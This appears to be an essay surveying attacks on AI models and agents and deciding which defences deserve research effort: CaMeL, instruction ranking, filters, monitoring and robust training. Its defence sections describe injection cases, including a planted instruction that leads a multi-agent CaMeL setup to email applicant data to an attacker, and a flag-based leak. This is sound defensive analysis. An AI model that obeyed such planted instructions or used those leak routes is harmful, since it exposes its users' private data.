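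Better algorithms also help an attacker only partly, because running one on a target still requires the target's weights. *Claudini* cites this as one reason the potential for serious misuse is limited. The algorithms do improve attacks on products built on open models, and anyone can use them because the code is public, but an attack on a closed commercial model must still be developed on another model and may not transfer.

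The same kind of loop works on prompts. *AutoRISE* (2026) describes a coding agent that repeatedly rewrites a program for generating jailbreaks, tests it on target models, and keeps the changes that raise its score, all without using gradients. Agents are therefore making prompt attacks cheaper while also improving gradient-based attacks, so prompt attacks may remain the cheaper option. In the invented example, a gradient-based attempt with a 10% chance of success would have to cost less than $4 to compete with prompts at their current price.

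Simple and sophisticated attacks are also getting harder to tell apart, as GPT-Red's attack on the vending machine showed. An attacker may soon be able to rent an agent with a great deal of computing power and expertise, and use it to carry out an attack as simple as sending a polite email.

### Two forecasts

In its published forecasts, the NCSC has mostly predicted that agents will multiply simple attacks. IT Pro's *AI-enabled cyber attacks exacerbated by digital divide in UK* reports that in May 2025 the NCSC predicted AI would increase the number and impact of intrusions up to 2027 by improving existing methods rather than creating new ones. The attacks of autumn 2026 fit that prediction well. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports that in June 2026 the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned that by 2028 attackers would probably use AI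 to exploit known flaws in old technology across critical infrastructure.

Under the cost model, cheaper attacks would be a serious problem even if attackers never learned a new trick. If agents cut every cost in the invented table by 90%, the order would stay the same, but a success with prompts would cost $4. Targets worth $10 to an attacker would become worth attacking, including small companies and private individuals whom attackers had previously ignored.

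The rival forecast is that agents will make sophisticated attacks common, and the evidence for it has grown quickly. Epoch AI reports that two leading models can consistently take over the UK AI Security Institute's realistic simulations of a company network, a task the institute estimates would take human experts several working days. On 1 December 2026, the NCSC announced that two models had solved the institute's hardest hacking test and called this "a significant step up in cyber capability". According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the test's designers had not planted any flaw for the models to find.

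These tests show what models can do when asked, but criminals may not have access to the best models or need them. The open models that attackers now use are cheap and capable enough for the attacks the NCSC has seen. Limits on access may not last long, though, because the strongest closed models have tended to have open rivals by the following year.

Faster repairs could keep the price of attacks from falling. Horne said that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the Linux kernel's maintainers had fixed more than a thousand in a month. But a repair protects only the people who install it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Mythos Outperforms GPT5.5 on Google Chrome Vulnerability Exploits, Says New Benchmark* reports that Anthropic's Mythos, with occasional hints, fully exploited 21 of 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. If agents can turn a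 published flaw into a working attack about half the time, anyone who is slow to update faces more danger than before. David Chismon of the NCSC expects AI to help attackers more than defenders for now, because nobody can yet rely on autonomous defences.

The two forecasts are compatible. Taking over a company network requires a long series of steps. Each may be familiar, but finding and connecting them is hard for a human. AI products can be attacked in the same way. The three-stage attack by Microsoft's testers took skill and patience, but an agent could probably learn to carry out similar attacks cheaply, and every step would still be an ordinary software fault or a prompt like those people write by hand.

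Lower costs alone would not make gradient-based attacks on language models common. Working prompts and conventional bugs would also have to become scarce, and attackers would need either products built on open models or adversarial strings that transfer between models much better than today's. Attacks on classifiers such as Gmail's file-type detector are closer to becoming common, because plain English doesn't work on them and agents can already do much of the programming.

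## Where defensive research effort should go

As AI agents make attacks cheaper, defenders have to decide what to work on first. Researchers have argued for four priorities: limiting what a fooled model can do, making models harder to fool, filtering out unskilled attackers, and looking for the strongest possible attacks. Defenders can pursue all four, so the disagreement is mostly about how much effort each should get.

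### Limiting what a fooled model can do

The best reason to secure the software around a model is that isolation and narrow permissions work even if nobody recognises the attack. An agent that must both read text from strangers and act for the user is harder to protect.

The best-known attempt is CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. People on both sides of the dispute over simple attacks helped to design it, including Daniel Fabian of Google's red team, and Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, who both worked on *The Attacker Moves Second*. CaMeL develops a 2023 proposal by Simon Willison to use two models and let only one of them see untrusted text. If an employee asks the email assistant to summarise a supplier's latest email and send the summary to a manager, only one of the models reads the supplier's email.

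1. **Plan.** A planning model sees the request and a description of the tools, but no emails. It writes a short Python program that finds the email, gets a summary of it and sends the summary to the manager.
2. **Read.** An interpreter, the software that runs the program, fetches the email and stores it out of the planning model's sight. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and writes the summary.
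3. **Label.** The interpreter records where each piece of data came from and who may read it. The summary inherits the email's labels.
4. **Check.** Before using a tool, the interpreter compares the labels with a security policy, such as a rule against sending private data to people who aren't allowed to read it.

If the supplier's email contains a hidden instruction to forward the profit forecast, the instruction reaches only the second model. It may spoil the summary, but it can't add a step to the program. However, if the employee asks the assistant to send a file to whatever address an email gives, an attacker can change the address without adding a step. The labels and policies are for this second kind of attack, which only a policy can stop.

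*The Attacker Moves Second* didn't test defences of this type, but several teams did in 2026. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) used simulated office tasks in which one agent delegates work to others. Averaged over five models, injections succeeded 12.9% of the time with no defence and 0.2% when every agent ran CaMeL. On a separate set of 112 professional tasks, CaMeL lowered the share completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. One difficulty is that the planning model must write code to handle a tool's output before seeing any. The security result is weaker than it looks, because the benchmark's attacks don't adapt and GPT-5.5 resisted all of them with no defence.

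Peters-Gill and colleagues had switched off CaMeL's policies. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) ran CaMeL with and without the policies on simulated banking tasks and compared it with their own agent, Randori. These are the results with GPT-5.2.

| System | Tasks completed when not under attack | Attacks resisted, in completed runs |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, policies off | 66.7% | 239 of 240 |
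| CaMeL, policies on | 37.5% | 231 of 231 |
| Randori | 75% | 430 of 432 |

The test had only 16 different tasks, so the completion rates could be off by 20 points or more. Still, the policies nearly halved CaMeL's usefulness and stopped very few extra attacks. Most of the protection came from planning before reading. In about two-thirds of the task-attack pairs, the program didn't need the tool that the attack relied on.

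Randori is more useful because its planning model can approve particular pieces of untrusted data in advance. In both attacks that succeeded against it, a user asked the agent to pay whatever bill was in a file after the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Tracking where data came from can't distinguish a real bill from a false one in the same file.

The main objection to such designs is this loss of usefulness, which isn't unique to CaMeL. Garby and colleagues cite another system that completed 15 of 21 tasks without its policies and 8 with them. Its designers suggest asking the user to confirm blocked actions, but Microsoft's red team exploited approval steps more consistently than any other weakness in agents. CaMeL is also much slower than simple filters, according to *ToolFence* (2026).

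Designs that sacrifice less usefulness may be possible. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) compared ten defences and found that CaMeL was the most effective overall, but also reduced usefulness the most on four of five models. Two other designs that restrict an agent's actions, Progent and the team's own ROPE, reduced usefulness by at most seven points and kept the attack success rate at or below 11% on every type of task.

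These guarantees also have gaps. Peters-Gill and colleagues put an instruction in a database of job applicants and asked three CaMeL agents to send a summary of the applicants to a colleague. The coordinating agent pasted the summary into its request to the agent that sends messages. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed the data to the attacker. Passing data between agents separately from instructions stopped every attack in the benchmark but reduced usefulness by about another three points.

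Garby and colleagues found a subtler leak. A program can set a flag that means "this customer is rich" and clear it only if the account balance is low. If the balance is high, the clearing step never runs, so CaMeL doesn't label the flag as secret, and the program can send an email that reveals the answer. A machine-checked proof rules out this kind of leak in Randori's interpreter. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that CaMeL trusts the user's first prompt completely. If an employee pastes a stranger's text into the request, that text goes directly to the planning model.

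### Training models to rank instructions

A more robust model protects every product built on it, and customers don't have to redesign anything. It can also prevent harm that limiting the model's tools would not stop, such as abusive text in a reply.

In 2024, researchers at OpenAI proposed training models to rank instructions by source. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, use four ranks: the system message, which contains the model provider's rules, then the product's developer, the user, and finally anything that a tool returns, including emails and web pages. The model starts with the set B₀ of all possible replies and works down the ranking. If Cᵢ is the set of replies that source i's instructions allow, then

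Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if any replies remain, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

The model follows a lower-ranked instruction only if it can do so without breaking a higher-ranked one. If the system message forbids revealing a PIN and the user asks for it, no reply can satisfy both, so the model ignores the user's request.

An attacking model writes a low-ranked message, tests it on the model being trained and revises it. A short program then grades the reply, and its score is harder to game than one from another model. Some tasks contain harmless requests that look forbidden, so that the model being trained doesn't learn to refuse everything.

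This training raised GPT-5-Mini's average score on 16 robustness tests from 84.1% to 94.1%. Its score against people who adapted their attacks rose from 63.8% to 88.2%. The model did as well as before on science and mathematics questions, but its win rate in chat comparisons with an older model fell from 71% to 66%, a much smaller loss than CaMeL's.

The main objection is that training only makes attacks less likely to work, and an attacker can often try again. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate rose to 78.6% by the 200th attempt. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, eight attempts would have reached 78.6%, so some cases must be much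 harder to break than others. Added safeguards lowered the rate at 200 attempts only to 57.1%.

Newer models resist attacks much better. According to The Decoder, attacks on Claude Opus 5 failed in all 129 browser scenarios that Anthropic tested in 2026. In a more general test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. These figures still depend on how strong the attacker is, as they did for Gemini 4 Argon.

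Ranking also has a gap. Read literally, the rule allows any planted instruction that doesn't conflict with a higher-ranked one. An email that asks for a copy of the summary doesn't contradict a request to write one, so the developer has to add a rule that such an email would break. Even then the model may not obey, because it has only learned a tendency to respect the ranking, whereas an operating system enforces its access levels in code. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) finds that a model can give a lower-ranked request too much weight internally.

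### Filtering out unskilled attackers

Most of the injections Google found on public web pages were crude, and a filter for well-known phrases would probably catch many of them. Apruzzese and colleagues think defences against attackers with limited knowledge deserve credit because such attackers are more common.

Ma and colleagues criticize filters, but their figures partly support this view. On GPT-4o-mini, the filter PIGuard stopped all of the benchmark's fixed attacks. It also cut the success rate of adaptive attacks by almost half, from 52.4% without a filter to 28.0%.

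However, an unskilled attacker can now pay for a model that does the skilled work. In these tests, the adaptive attacker was a commercial model that rewrote each injection at most six times. It was not told which defence it faced, and its only feedback was how often each version had worked. A criminal could get similar feedback by counting the payments that arrive.

Filters can also make agents less useful. PIGuard and another filter, ProtectAI, cut the number of ordinary tasks that agents completed by a quarter to a half on every model, because they removed harmless text that the agents needed. The filters were weakest when the user's request was vague, such as an order to do everything on a to-do list at some web address, where an injection can look like just another item. Attacks got past PIGuard 54.2% of the time on these requests, but only 17.3% of the time when the user had specified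 the whole task.

Monitoring has fewer of these drawbacks. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2023) recommends having people check a random sample of a model's decisions. If they check 3,000 and find no attacks, the company can be 95% confident that attacks make up less than 0.1% of all decisions, provided the checkers would recognise one. The paper also suggests looking for odd behaviour. For example, a customer in France who translates between many pairs of languages but never uses French may be trying to copy the model.

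### Searching for the strongest attacks

Worst-case research tests all the other defences. Without it, customers would have had little reason to doubt the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues retested. Even developers who try to adapt their attacks may not try hard enough. A 2020 study cited by Ma and colleagues broke 13 defences, mostly for image classifiers, that their designers had already tested against adaptive attacks. Worst-case research can also give defenders a head start, as it did with Gmail's file-type detector.

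Critics often complain that researchers imagine attackers who are too powerful. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry. They found that all six of the most studied types of attack were relevant in practice, but that research papers often assumed more access to training data, or more queries to the model, than companies allow. If researchers judge every defence against an impossibly powerful attacker, they may reject some that would work well. Published attacks also help criminals, particularly when the code is included.

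The complaint is a good reason to choose attackers more carefully while still testing just as hard. The attacker in *AutoDojo* had no access to weights or gradients, yet it exposed weaknesses in defences that had looked perfect.

### The proposals of Apruzzese and colleagues

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese and colleagues propose making research on attacks more useful, partly by having threat models describe the whole system, because attackers rarely care about fooling a model for its own sake. A paper on the email assistant would have to explain how the outsider's message gets in, what the outsider can see and how the forecast gets out.

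Apruzzese and colleagues also want researchers to define their terms. Their poster shows that some papers give a "white-box" attacker the training data and others don't. Some "black-box" attackers have no similar model to practise on, while others start with one already trained for the same task. The success rates that two papers report for "black-box" attacks may therefore not be comparable.

The proposal on costs would count human labour as well as queries and computing. The poster quotes a view that the expensive part of cybercrime is building a tool that produces varied attacks with no recognisable signature, rather than calculating an adversarial example. Labour is hard to measure, and agents are changing its price quickly. A paper could therefore list expert hours, the model used and computing separately, so that readers can update the total.

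Apruzzese and colleagues would still give credit to a defence that stops only attackers with limited knowledge, but developers could use this as an excuse for weak tests. A sensible compromise is to report results against both a realistic attacker and the strongest one available, and to state clearly which attackers the defence stops.

Their other proposals are about cooperation. Companies could pay researchers for finding flaws, make joint projects easier to arrange and publish outlines of how their systems work. Only half of the papers they reviewed came with source code, so they would like more researchers to release it and colleagues to treat any mistakes this reveals as a chance to learn.

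### Whether a product needs a robust model

Raff and colleagues argue that most companies don't need a model that resists adversarial attacks. Making one can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary training, and the resulting model is usually less accurate. A company can often lower the risk more cheaply by changing the process around the model.

In one example, criminals defrauded a Chinese tax office that checked identities by face recognition, using stolen photographs and deepfakes to obtain $77 million. The office could have made the fraud much harder without improving its face recognition, by registering people in person and giving each of them a cryptographic key.

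Their cost model makes the trade-off clearer. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, z the accuracy lost by making it robust, p the share of inputs that are attacks, and k the cost of a successful attack divided by the cost of an ordinary error. Assume that attacks always fool the ordinary model, and fool the robust one only as often as normal inputs do. Leaving out the cost of training, the two models are equally good when

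k × p × (A − z) = (1 − p) × z.

A robust model is worth having when the savings from stopping attacks exceed the cost of its extra mistakes on normal inputs. Raff and colleagues consider a model that is 95% accurate and faces attacks on 1% of inputs. If a successful attack costs the same as an ordinary error, a robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate to break even. If a successful attack costs 100 times as much, the robust model could be wrong more than half the time and still break even. The case for a robust model therefore depends heavily on this cost ratio, which varies enormously between products.

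Raff and colleagues are mostly right about a company that builds the email assistant on someone else's model. The company can't retrain the model, and limits on images, tools and permissions will protect the assistant better than anything the company could do to the model. The argument is much weaker for the model's developer, who can spread the cost of training over all its customers. Training the model to rank instructions also reduces accuracy only slightly, so z is small. Raff and colleagues make an exception for successful model suppliers, governments and banks.

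Malware filters are the clearest case for robustness, as Raff and colleagues acknowledge. Researchers reverse-engineered the antivirus product Cylance, found text that it associated with safe programs, and added that text to malware so that the product would accept it. Anyone could buy Cylance and do the same, and Raff and colleagues saw few alternatives to a robust model.

Gmail's file-type detector illustrates the formula. Training it to resist 10-byte changes lowered its accuracy from 99% to 97%. If a successful attack does as much harm as an ordinary error, the training is worthwhile only when attacks make up more than 2% of files. If an attack does 100 times as much harm, the training is worthwhile when about one file in 4,900 is an attack. Google chose a secret key instead, so even in this case the best repair came partly from outside machine learning.

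Other detectors reveal much less to outsiders. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* argues that protecting network intrusion detectors against gradient-based attacks takes a lot of resources and achieves little. It considers simple changes made without any knowledge of the detector to be a more practical threat.

The developer of an open model can't control the software that other people put around it, so only protection built into the model is sure to ship with it. Robustness can help companies that build on the model, although attackers can study the weights for as long as they like. It does much less to prevent misuse by someone who downloads the model, because that person can retrain it to stop refusing. Robust training therefore isn't a full substitute for surrounding controls, and the developer has to consider the remaining risk before release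 because nobody can recall the weights afterwards.

Raff and colleagues also warn that their advice will go out of date. If a company improves only its ordinary security, adversarial attacks will eventually become the easiest way in, as the cost model for attackers also predicts. In a 2025 version of their paper, they call for more realistic threat models in benchmarks, while still defending laboratory research for what it reveals about how models work.

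### A company's budget and a field's agenda

A company planning next year's security budget has to choose among existing defences, and because the budget is limited, it should give heavy weight to how often each attack occurs. The recorded breaches suggest starting with credentials, permissions, updates and isolation. After that, the company can look for a model that has done well against adaptive injections, and test any filter on its own tasks to see how much useful work it blocks. Severity also matters, so a leak that would destroy the company deserves attention even if it is unlikely.

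How often an attack occurs is a much worse guide for a research field. Wrong permissions are common, but developers already know how to correct them, so another research paper would add little. Research is most valuable where no good defence exists, the possible harm is serious and a solution will take years. Willison proposed the two-model idea behind CaMeL in 2023, the full design followed in 2025, and researchers were still finding leaks in it in 2026. If researchers had waited for many injection breaches, they would have started too late.

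By these criteria, the strongest case is for designs that limit what agents can do without making them much less useful. Agents can already spend money and run code, and people typically give them the vague requests that leave them most exposed to attack. Worst-case testing comes next, because it shows which designs deserve more work and costs little compared with training a large model.

Robust training is expensive, but AI companies have commercial reasons to fund it, and outside researchers can contribute tests and training data. New filters deserve less effort because attackers can often get around them within a few tries. Gradient-based attacks on file classifiers, image classifiers and open models deserve more attention than gradient-based suffixes for closed chatbots, because the suffixes rarely transfer to those chatbots and attackers have easier methods.
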